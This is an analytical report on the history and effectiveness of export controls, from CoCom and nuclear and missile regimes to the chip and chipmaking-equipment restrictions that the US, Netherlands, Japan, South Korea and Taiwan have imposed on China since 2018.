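In the 1980s the United States had already begun to treat China more leniently than the Soviet Union, because it wanted a counterweight to Moscow. In 1983 it opened up sales of advanced technology to China. After the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989 it stopped selling China arms, but most civilian technology remained available. According to Levin and colleagues, most American high-tech exports to China between 2000 and 2012 either needed no licence or received one. European governments left dual-use sales largely uncontrolled.

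American officials tried to keep China about two generations behind the leading edge in chipmaking equipment by refusing or delaying licences for the newest machines. In 2002, GAO found that China had narrowed its lag from seven to ten years in 1986 to two years or less, and that no other Wassenaar member was concerned about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. American refusals therefore mostly moved the orders to European and Japanese firms. A 2007 American rule on sales to China's military largely did not affect commercial chip plants.

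Chinese toolmakers had also begun to undermine some of the controls. In 2015 BIS concluded that its restriction on certain etching machines no longer served its purpose, because a Chinese firm was making comparable ones. That was three years before the United States began its present campaign, so at least some Chinese substitutes were not a response to it.

### From the Soviet Union to China

The Soviet case shows that an embargo by many countries can leak badly for decades, and that a determined government can produce advanced chips in spite of it. It cannot show how much effect the controls had, because there was no otherwise similar country that could buy freely. East Germany had both central planning and the embargo, so it doesn't help much to separate their effects.

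Most of the differences between China and the Soviet Union make controls look less promising. China's chip firms compete for customers and sell to the world's largest electronics industry, so they have incentives to improve their products that Soviet managers lacked. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most a tenth of the CoCom countries' total, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Even the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, which considers the Cold War controls a success, attributes part of that success to the communist countries' isolation from Western trade.

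Levin and colleagues thought in 2023 that China still shared some Soviet weaknesses, such as poor links between universities and companies. Lind and Mastanduno disagree and point to China's success with solar cells and batteries as proof that its firms can absorb foreign technology and improve on it. Their evidence is stronger on this point, although both products are easier to make than advanced chips.

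Changes in the machines also favour today's controls. Soviet buyers could smuggle in a chip line one machine at a time, and their engineers had some hope of copying what arrived. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and buyers need its engineers to keep them running. CoCom never had a chokepoint that narrow, so its failure to keep ordinary chipmaking equipment out of the Soviet Union is weak evidence about whether the Dutch government can keep EUV machines out of China.

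## Other technologies controlled through a component

CoCom tried to withhold thousands of products. The chip controls depend more on a few inputs, so they more closely resemble cases where governments tried to hold back a whole technology by restricting one part of it.

### Centrifuges and missiles

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium, raising the share of the rare isotope that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. Its rotor, a thin-walled tube, spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts towards the wall. Each machine separates very little, so a weapons programme needs hundreds or thousands of them, with rotors made of very strong metal or carbon fibre. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven governments founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. The group now has 48 members, and its control lists include centrifuge parts.

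Pakistan got around these controls. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco, and he took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan then bought parts from European firms, often before governments had added them to export control lists, and could enrich uranium for a bomb by the mid-1980s. Khan's network later sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Iran started its programme in 1985 but did not enrich uranium to reactor grade until 2006. Libya had money, designs and parts, but still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Libya's parts went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, according to the Belfer Center's *Nonproliferation Strategy in the Centrifuge Age*.

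Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that such controls still have much effect. He argues that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his count of 14 countries that acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", and his view that access to technology stopped being a barrier in the 1970s and 1980s. Libya's failure shows that "nearly any state" may be too strong, but it doesn't refute the claim about simple machines, because Libya was trying to assemble a more demanding design from bought parts. The small number of nuclear-armed states is also weak evidence that the controls work, because many countries that could build a bomb have chosen not to.

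Controls on centrifuge parts cost suppliers little, since few civilian customers want the parts. The same is true of most parts made specially for missiles. Seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Members agree to refuse most exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and of the main parts for those missiles. Argentina abandoned its Condor II missile in the early 1990s after its European suppliers withdrew, though it was also short of money and under American pressure. The regime's rules did not bind North Korea, which had never joined. It copied Soviet Scud missiles obtained from Egypt, then sold the copies to Iran and Syria.

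India's rocket programme is a clearer case of one withheld part. In 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to sell India engines that burn liquid hydrogen, and the technology to make them. The United States objected under the missile rules, and in 1993 Russia cancelled the technology transfer but still sold seven finished engines. India first successfully flew an engine of its own in January 2014. The twenty-year gap is an upper limit on the delay, because India would have needed years even with Russian help. The military benefit of blocking the transfer was also doubtful, because liquid hydrogen has to stay below about −250 °C, which makes it a poor fuel for a missile that must be ready to launch.

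### Jet engines

The turbine blades in a fighter engine work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal and run cooling air through fine channels inside it. A rival cannot learn how to cast thousands of blades without hidden flaws by examining finished ones, just as it cannot learn how to make ASML's machines by examining them.

The American and European arms embargoes of 1989 stopped sales of military engines to China. China had begun developing its own engine, the WS-10, a few years earlier. The WS-10 entered service around 2010 but was unreliable at first, and it took about another decade before it could replace Russian engines in China's newest fighters. Russia sold China complete engines throughout this period, so the Chinese air force had modern aircraft even though China could not make the engines for them itself.

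The embargo probably caused only part of this delay. In 1975, when relations were better, the British firm Rolls-Royce sold China a licence to make its Spey engine, with drawings and training. Chinese engineers assembled a few by 1980 but did not complete a version made entirely from Chinese parts until about 2003. The project stalled for years because it lacked money and a suitable aircraft. Even so, China took more than two decades with the full documentation, which suggests that inexperience held it back more than the embargo did.

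Western engine makers lost little, because they kept selling China civilian engines. The C919, China's new airliner, uses engines from CFM, a joint venture of American and French firms. The US government suspended licences for those engines in 2025, in the same weeks as it restricted chip design software, but soon restored the licences.

### Satellites without American parts

In 1999 the United States began treating commercial satellites and their parts as munitions. Congress had ordered the change over fears that American satellite firms had helped China improve its rockets while investigating launch failures. From then on, a European satellite containing a single controlled American part needed American permission to fly on a Chinese rocket.

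The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space and its predecessor responded with satellites that they advertised as free of controlled American parts. China launched one of these, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. By then China was also building its own large communications satellites. The control therefore delayed Chinese launches of foreign satellites by several years at most.

American manufacturers blamed the rules for much of their decline. Their share of the world's satellite sales fell from over 60% in the late 1990s to around 40% a decade later, according to industry figures. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, since the telecommunications bust after 2000 cut orders and European firms were improving. The European product also relied more on American parts than advertised. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex settled charges that it had exported controlled parts without the right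 licences, some of which had ended up in Chinese satellites, and Thales Alenia dropped the product. The United States loosened the rules for most countries in 2014 but kept its ban on launches from China.

### Japan's chemicals for South Korean chipmakers

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three chemicals to South Korea: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (used in displays). Japan said South Korea had been careless with sensitive goods. News media mostly described the rule as retaliation for South Korean court rulings on forced labour during the Second World War. According to DHL, South Korea was buying 94% of its fluorinated polyimide, 92% of its photoresist and 44% of its hydrogen fluoride from Japan.

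Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compared these shipments with Japan's exports of similar chemicals and its exports to other countries. They found very different results for the three:

- **Hydrogen fluoride:** Exports to South Korea fell by 96.8% in the first three months. South Korea bought more from the United States and Taiwan instead, and its total imports changed little.
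- **Photoresist:** Total exports hardly changed, because Japan had restricted only certain types, chiefly those for EUV machines, which made up less than 1% of the category by weight. But the value of South Korea's imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold.
- **Fluorinated polyimide:** There was no visible change, probably because the rule covered only some grades.

The Belgian photoresist came from a joint venture between JSR, one of Japan's main producers, and the research centre Imec. Samsung had found a source outside Japan but still depended on a Japanese firm's knowledge, so the case provides little evidence of how quickly a country could replace Japanese expertise in EUV resist.

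South Korea did find domestic replacements for hydrogen fluoride. By January 2020 the Korean firm Soulbrain could mass-produce the acid at the highest purity, according to Moon, in *Korea Achieves First Self-Reliance in 'Hydrofluoric Acid'*. Six months is very short for a new chipmaking material, so Soulbrain probably already had most of the skill but lacked customers willing to switch. Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports... What's Behind It?* reports that the Japanese producer Morita resumed shipments the same month. Many of its customers' orders did not return. Makioka and Zhang found that Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea were still depressed in 2021. The Taipei Times had reported in August 2019 that suppliers feared such losses.

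Japan kept its South Korean market for the other two chemicals, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide. Shilov (2019) reports in *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea* that Japan allowed three-year licences for some photoresist in December 2019. South Korea's imports of both chemicals from Japan rose in 2020, ETNews reports. The controls did not clearly hurt South Korea's chip exports either. Those exports dipped at the end of 2019, but the world market for memory chips was weak at the time.

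### China's rare-earth quotas

In July 2010 China, which mined 98% of the world's rare earths, cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. That September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near disputed islands, and China halted shipments to Japan. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that prices rose by factors of 10 to 45, depending on the element, and stayed high for about five years. China removed the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

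Buyers responded mainly by using less rare earth material. As early as 2010, Toyota, Honda and other carmakers said they were working on products with little or no rare-earth content. Alfaro and colleagues found a surge of patents outside China for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them. They also found that foreign industries heavily dependent on rare earths increased their exports faster than other industries in the same countries. Between 2010 and 2018, exports from an industry one standard deviation more dependent than average grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, or about 3% over the whole period.

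The gain is small, and growing demand for electric cars and wind turbines in the same years may explain some of it. But Alfaro and colleagues did not find the same pattern in China, where rare earths stayed cheap, so demand probably does not explain all of it. In their model, new technology eventually offsets nearly all of the harm to other countries.

New mines helped much less. An Australian company opened a processing plant in Malaysia in 2013, while the main American mine reopened, went bankrupt and resumed work only in 2018. China still processes about 90% of the world's rare earths, so it could use the same chokepoint again in 2025. Its customers had found ways to use less but still hadn't learned to produce their own. The equivalent response to a chip control would be software that needs fewer chips, which China could develop years before it builds its own EUV machine.

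### Chips for Russian weapons

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and others restricted exports of the chips and machines that Russia uses to make weapons. They agreed on a list of 50 types of "common high priority" goods, with chips in the top tier. The coalition included nearly every maker of advanced chips but did not include China, Hong Kong, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates, where traders could buy chips and resell them to Russia.

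Researchers disagree about how far Russia's imports fell:

| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Egorov and colleagues | All sanctioned products, through 2023 | Down 27% |
| KSE Institute | Battlefield goods, January to October 2023 | Down 10% |
| Risinger and colleagues | The 50 high-priority types | Down by more than half for an extended period |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | High-priority types, 2021 to 2023 | Other suppliers fully replaced 73% of them |

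*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) uses Russian customs records, which show where goods were made as well as where they were shipped from. Direct imports of sanctioned goods fell by 55%, and rerouting offset about half of the loss. Roughly two thirds of the extra goods arriving from countries friendly to Russia had been made in the sanctioning countries.

The two estimates from the Kyiv School of Economics are the hardest to reconcile. KSE Institute's *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) gives the 10% fall. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found a much larger fall, but they had to use exporting countries' records because Russia had stopped publishing its own. They warn that this method undercounts goods that evade the controls, so the true fall was probably less than half.

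*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) counts types of product, so a roller bearing counts as much as a processor. Russia could replace most types and still be short of chips. Risinger and colleagues report that chips were among the hardest goods to replace. Before the war, Russia bought about $20 million of chips a month from the Netherlands. Hong Kong later became its largest source, but sold it less than the Netherlands had.

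By 2025 Russia was also paying Chinese suppliers about four times what their other customers paid for high-priority goods, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*. Some of that gap existed before the war and may reflect better or different products in the same customs category. Comparing price changes removes much of this problem. According to a Bank of Finland study described in Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, Chinese prices for sanctioned goods rose by 87% for Russia between 2021 and 2024, but by only 9% for other buyers. China's sales of ball bearings to Russia rose by 76% in value while falling by 13% in volume. Trade figures in dollars can therefore make a control appear to have failed when fewer goods are getting through.

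Threats against banks closed at least one route for a while. Russia's monthly imports of one group of electronics from India rose from under $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. The US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks in July, and by September these imports had fallen to $7 million.

Russia nevertheless kept making missiles. It ordered 598 Iskander-type ballistic missiles for 2024 and 643 for 2025, according to procurement documents cited in Missile Matters' *How Many Ballistic Missiles Is Russia Producing?*, though actual output was probably lower. B4Ukraine's *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin* reports that a Ukrainian anti-corruption group analysed the navigation system of one of these missiles and found that 78% of the components it could identify were American.

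A missile needs so few chips that even very high chip prices hardly matter. If a $2 million missile contains $10,000 worth of chips (both figures are invented), quadrupling their price makes the missile 1.5% more expensive. An AI data centre needs tens of thousands of processors, which make up much of its cost, so scarcity and higher prices would hurt it far more.

Russia's wider economy suffered more than its missile production. Egorov and colleagues found that Russian firms that had depended on sanctioned imports lost 14% of their revenue compared with similar firms, and science and technology firms lost about 20%. Suppliers lost little because Russia, unlike China, had bought a very small share of the coalition's exports of high-priority goods.

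### Why some delays lasted longer

The times in this table are rough and include delays that the controls did not cause:

| Input withheld | Where buyers could turn | Skill needed to make it | Commercial demand | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter engines for China | Russia, for finished engines | Very high | Low | About 30 years |
| Rocket engines for India | Russia, for finished engines | High | Low | Up to 20 years |
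| Centrifuge parts | Smugglers | Moderate | Low | A few years to 20; Libya gave up |
| American satellite parts | European firms | High | High | Up to 8 years |
| Rare earths | Almost nowhere | Moderate | High | 5 years of high prices |
| Hydrogen fluoride for South Korea | United States, Taiwan, domestic firms | Moderate | High | About 6 months |
| Chips for Russian weapons | Traders in China and Hong Kong | High | High | Months |

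Controls caused the longest delays when a country had to learn to make the product itself. Buying it from a seller outside the coalition, if there was one, usually took months. Russian traders could find American chips in Hong Kong within a year, but that brought Russia no closer to making them. A control on finished AI processors therefore resembles the Russian case, and a control on lithography machines resembles the jet engine case, except that China could buy finished engines from Russia and has no such supplier for EUV machines.

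Commercial demand shortened the wait for substitutes. Soulbrain had Samsung and SK Hynix as potential customers as soon as its acid was pure enough, while a maker of centrifuge rotors or fighter engines has one government to sell to. Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers also have a large commercial market, which should help them. Demand also helped Russia because many of the chips in its weapons go into civilian products too, so traders could find them in many places.

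The buyer's size has mixed effects. A large country can pay for research for longer, as China did with engines for thirty years, whereas Argentina and Libya gave up. But a buyer that needs only small quantities can smuggle them more easily, which helped Russia's missile makers.

How long a control lasts matters to investors as well as to the target. Five years of rare-earth quotas were enough to get new mines running, but prices then fell and the mines struggled to survive. Japan kept its licensing rule for hydrogen fluoride but let Morita resume shipments after six months. Japanese exporters still lost business, partly because South Korean chipmakers had already turned to other suppliers.

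Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of five factors, and famous cases are not a random sample. People remember Pakistan because it succeeded and Libya because it publicly surrendered its equipment. Historians have little to study when a government never starts a programme because it expects to be refused the parts, or when everyone ignores a minor control. Governments also tend to control inputs they already believe are hard to replace, which makes controls look more effective than they would be on an ordinary product. Kemp's history of centrifuge development in twenty countries is closer to a full count, but it also leaves out the countries that never tried.

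## The five governments' rules since 2018

The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all restrict some chip technology, but their laws give them very different powers. American officials rely mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of August 2018, which covers exports, resale from one foreign country to another and resale within a foreign country. BIS can change its rules without prior notice. The other four governments built their export laws mostly around agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement.

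### Withholding EUV machines and cutting off Huawei

The Dutch government kept EUV machines out of China without writing a new rule. The machines were already on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to sell one there. ASML received a licence in 2018, but it expired in mid-2019, before the company had shipped the machine. After American officials lobbied it, the Dutch government did not renew the licence.

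Cutting Huawei off from foreign foundries required a new rule. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, TSMC could still make its chips in Taiwan. A year later, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei-designed chips that foreign foundries made with American equipment. In August 2020 it extended the rule again, to chips that other companies had designed, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

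According to American guidance on the rule, *General Prohibition No. 3*, exporters need an American licence if three main conditions are met: they know that the item is going to a listed Huawei company; the plant is outside the United States; and any equipment essential to production there, including testing equipment, is a direct product of certain American technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its answers to exporters that this applies to foreign companies too.

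BIS then used the Huawei rule as a model. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, BIS announced similar rules for Russia within a day of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and later that year for Chinese organisations that it linked to advanced computing and weapons.

### Which chips need a licence

The rules for China as a whole began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A processor needed a licence if it reached two thresholds. One was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for its links to other chips. The other was 4,800 on a measure now called total processing performance (TPP):

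TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

NVIDIA's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992. The A800 had the same TPP but slower links, so it needed no licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) dropped the link-speed test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A processor now falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The density test stops designers from escaping the rule by splitting a large processor into several small ones. A second category starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

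| Processor | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP | Density | 2022 thresholds | 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

NVIDIA designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, and the chip falls just short of both limits in the second category. BIS also extended the licence requirement in 2023 to dozens of countries from which traders might resell chips to China.

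BIS counts a chip plant as advanced if it makes processors at 16 nm or below, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. For working memory (DRAM), the original limit was a half-pitch of 18 nm.

### The Dutch and Japanese lists

In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding on chipmaking machines. They never published a text, so the national rules that followed are the best evidence of what they agreed. CSIS notes that the Dutch and Japanese governments announced their plans in March, but Japan did not enforce its plans until July and the Netherlands waited until September, which gave Chinese chipmakers months to stock up.

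Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list under a 1949 foreign trade law. The equipment includes machines for cleaning, deposition, etching, lithography and inspection. The rule does not name China, but China is not among the 42 countries and regions for which Japan offers simpler licences. The Dutch government used an article of EU law that lets member states control unlisted goods for public security reasons.

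The Dutch rule covers an immersion machine if it can print features of 45 nm or less and its overlay error is at most 1.5 nm. Wassenaar also had a 45 nm limit, but immersion machines escaped it because of an assumption in the formula for resolution. Wassenaar set k1 at 0.35, while the new rule set it at 0.25:

- Wassenaar: 0.35 × 193 nm / 1.35 = 50 nm
- The new rule: 0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35 = 36 nm

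The overlay limit still didn't cover two older models, the NXT:1970 and NXT:1980. ASML rated the NXT:1980 at about 1.6 nm, although in 2015 it had also quoted 1.2 nm for one version. In October 2023 BIS required an American licence for machines with an overlay error of up to 2.4 nm if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese plant. It exempted countries that controlled these machines themselves. The Dutch government began controlling them in September 2024, so ASML now applies to it for export licences.

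Japan added certain electron microscopes and technology for the newest type of transistor to its export control list in 2024, and the Netherlands added some measuring and inspection machines to its list in April 2025.

### The American rules of December 2024

In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 140 organisations to the Entity List and changed 14 existing entries, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. On the same day, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking machines.

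The HBM rule covers any stack that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area. A typical HBM3 stack delivers 819 gigabytes per second from about 110 square millimetres, or 7.4 per square millimetre, and BIS said every stack then in production exceeded the limit. BIS chose density over total speed so that buyers could not avoid the limit by using more, smaller stacks. Under the rule, officials presume approval when the buyer in China belongs to a company from elsewhere, and refusal when the buyer is Chinese.

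BIS also replaced the 18 nm half-pitch limit for DRAM. Manufacturers had found that they could fit in more memory without shrinking the half-pitch, by using more compact cells or stacking them. The new limits applied to the area of a memory cell and the amount of memory per square millimetre. BIS changed them again about six weeks later.

A less noticed change concerned licence keys, the codes that unlock software. If BIS puts a Chinese chip designer on the Entity List, the designer's software supplier may now need an export licence to renew the key to a program the designer already uses.

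### The foreign direct product rule, step by step

The December 2024 rules also extended American control over foreign machines. Suppose a South Korean company builds a machine that etches the deep holes in HBM, and wants to sell it to a Chinese chipmaker. To find out whether it needs an American licence, it would have to go through these steps:

1. **Is the machine on the American list?** The list includes machines designed to etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2% variation. This one qualifies.
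2. **Is it going to a restricted country?** The rule covers Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China.
3. **Does it have a link to American technology?** The link exists if the company made the machine with certain American technology or software, or with equipment based on them. It also exists if the machine contains a part made that way, such as a single chip. BIS presumes that every chip plant uses some American equipment, so any machine with a chip in it probably qualifies.
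4. **Does an exemption apply?** BIS exempts companies shipping from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. It also exempts countries whose own list and licensing policy match the American ones. Neither exemption is open to a company with a Chinese parent.
5. **Will BIS grant the licence?** If the buyer is a Chinese company making advanced chips, BIS presumes refusal. For some other buyers it decides case by case.

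The South Korean company therefore needs a licence from Washington. A Japanese company could ship the same machine from Japan without one, though it might need a Japanese licence. BIS justified the list of 33 countries partly by saying that their governments have the power to control important machines. A country with that power can therefore be exempt even if it seldom refuses a sale.

A second rule covers a wider range of machines, including ordinary ones, when the buyer is one of certain plants on the Entity List. It mostly exempts the same 33 countries. The older Huawei rule, by contrast, has no exemption for shipments from Japan, according to TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that writes about export compliance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) listed ten such rules that December, each with its own products and destinations,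 so a company that passes one rule's test may still fail another's.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Another rule from that January, which stayed in place, told foundries and packaging companies how to check the designers whose chips they handle (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The companies must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI processor unless it comes from an approved designer or they can show otherwise.

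In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100 processors. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence.

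The same rule narrowed the ways foundries can show that a chip is unrestricted, and formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer is American-owned. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so even the most important American chip rules may now come from outside BIS.

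### How the five governments' powers compare

In March 2025 CSIS found that no American ally had publicly listed Chinese AI or chip companies as the United States does. Taiwan did so in June 2025, adding Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies now need a permit to sell them controlled goods. TSMC had already stopped making Huawei's chips, so the listing probably matters more for Taiwanese firms that supply materials or help build chip plants.

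With that change, the comparison looks like this:

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items listed beyond international agreements | AI chips, HBM, many machines | Advanced machines | 23 types of equipment, with later additions | Can add its own | Can add its own |
| Named buyers | Huawei, SMIC, Naura and many others | Only through sanctions | Weapons and military | Limited powers | Huawei, SMIC and others |
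| End uses | Weapons, military, advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, large data centres | Weapons, military; EU law may allow more | Weapons, military | Weapons, military | Weapons, military |
| Services | Work for advanced chip plants in China | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction; industrial secrets under another law | Weapons of mass destruction; help for Chinese chipmakers under other laws |
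| Reach abroad | Yes | No real equivalent | No real equivalent | No real equivalent | No real equivalent |
| China named | Yes | No | No | No | In part |

An export control can fail if it doesn't apply abroad. A World Bank analysis cited by CSIS found that after Japan restricted chemical exports to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. Japan had no rule like the American one to stop them.

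But weaker laws do not explain every difference. The Netherlands and Japan already had the power to list machines before 2023, and CSIS concludes that allied governments' willingness to act also matters.

### Gaps between the rules

**Older immersion machines** are the most important gap in the controls on Chinese production of 7 nm chips. The Dutch government can license the sale even of models on its control list. The American threshold does not cover machines with an overlay error above 2.4 nm, such as ASML's immersion machines from 2010, which have an error of 3 nm. A plant using those 2010 machines would have more trouble with multi-patterning, however. The American rules also distinguish between advanced and ordinary plants, and a chipmaker could buy a machine for an ordinary plant and use it in an advanced one.

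**Subcomponents** help Chinese toolmakers build their own machines. The United States requires licences for listed parts going to these companies, even if another firm builds them into something else first. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, told the US Senate in February 2023 that the agreement with the Netherlands and Japan had no equivalent rule. Chinese toolmakers could therefore still buy a Japanese pump or German lens if it was not on a national control list and no American rule covered it. This gap may eventually matter more than sales of finished machines, because it could help China stop needing foreign ones.

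**Servicing** is unrestricted in the Netherlands and Japan unless it involves listed goods, software or technology, or helps a weapons programme. The United States cannot easily close this gap alone, because the foreign direct product rule does not cover the work of foreign engineers. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, is meant to bring allied restrictions up to the American level.

**Subsidiaries** that are not on the US Entity List can sometimes buy what their listed parent companies cannot. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule, which applied Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 as part of the truce with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

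Until then, exporters have to rely partly on warning signs that BIS published in December 2024. One is a new customer that shares senior managers with a listed company or asks for a product designed for one. Another is an ordinary chip plant that is physically connected to an advanced one, because BIS treats the two buildings as a single plant unless the exporter can show otherwise. Checking for these signs should catch careless buyers, but a company that knows them can hire different managers and order a standard product.

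### What officials decide case by case

South Korean chipmakers depend on American permission to install American machines in their plants in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. The American rules of October 2022 would have stopped both companies from installing the machines, so BIS gave them a one-year exemption. In October 2023 it made the permission open-ended under a programme for trusted buyers.

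BIS withdrew that status in 2025. Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026) reports that both companies have needed a new American licence each year since the start of 2026, but are still upgrading their Chinese plants. They had not received their 2027 licences by early December 2026, according to 권's *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* (2026).

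The delay has already affected investment in the United States. *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026) reported that SK Hynix was considering a $45 billion flash memory project in New York, but that Washington was holding back approval for American machines at Dalian. SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, had hoped to pay for the New York plants by expanding Dalian. Reuters reported in early December that Solidigm had dropped the plan, though the company says only that it has no firm plans.

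None of these decisions appears in the rules on machines. The US government likewise imposed the requirement for the H20 in 2025 by writing to NVIDIA rather than changing the published thresholds. The Dutch government also withdrew part of a licence for two of ASML's newer immersion machines around the end of 2023, and the public learned of it from ASML.

Two countries can also control the same items but make different licensing decisions. American officials generally presume they will refuse licences for restricted chips going to China, but CSIS cites a July 2023 report that Japan would not apply that presumption to its 23 types of equipment. American law keeps individual licence applications confidential, so outsiders usually learn about decisions from company statements and leaks, or infer them from later shipments.

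## Why allies join or refuse

Governments with similar legal powers make different licensing decisions partly because their companies would lose different amounts and Chinese retaliation would hurt some countries more than others. Some governments also depend far more on the United States than others do.

### What each ally could lose

| | Business in China | Reliance on the United States |
|---|---|---|
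| Netherlands | Nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 | American parts in ASML's machines; defence through NATO |
| Japan | About two fifths of Tokyo Electron's revenue in the year to March 2025 | Defence treaty and American bases |
| South Korea | Large Samsung and SK Hynix memory plants | American licences to equip those plants; defence treaty and American troops |
| Taiwan | About a tenth of TSMC's revenue in 2024 | Most of its imported weapons; possible help against a Chinese attack |

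The ASML figure comes from Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act*. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) gives about a fifth, probably for a more recent period. Tighter controls would not eliminate all of this revenue. Darroch (2026) reports in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* that the investment bank JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% in case the controls come into force.

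Tokyo Electron depends even more on Chinese customers, and it competes directly with American firms in etching and deposition. China has also put pressure on Japan recently. In January 2026, during a dispute over the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) reports that in September the Japanese government protested against Chinese measures limiting Japanese exports of a chemical used in chipmaking. These disputes may make Japan more cautious about new controls, or persuade it that caution offers little protection from Chinese pressure.

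South Korea sold about half of its chip exports to mainland China and Hong Kong in 2024. China has also retaliated against it before. In 2017, after South Korea accepted an American missile defence system, China closed shops owned by the Korean company Lotte and stopped group tours to South Korea. But the United States can also put pressure on South Korea through its licences for Korean chip plants in China.

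Taiwan has the strongest reason to cooperate. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, and TSMC earns far more from American customers than from Chinese ones. Cooperating still meant giving up Huawei, TSMC's second-largest customer, in 2020. Taiwan is a poor test of why allies cooperate, though, because fear of China, dependence on the United States and low commercial costs all favor cooperation, which makes their effects hard to separate.

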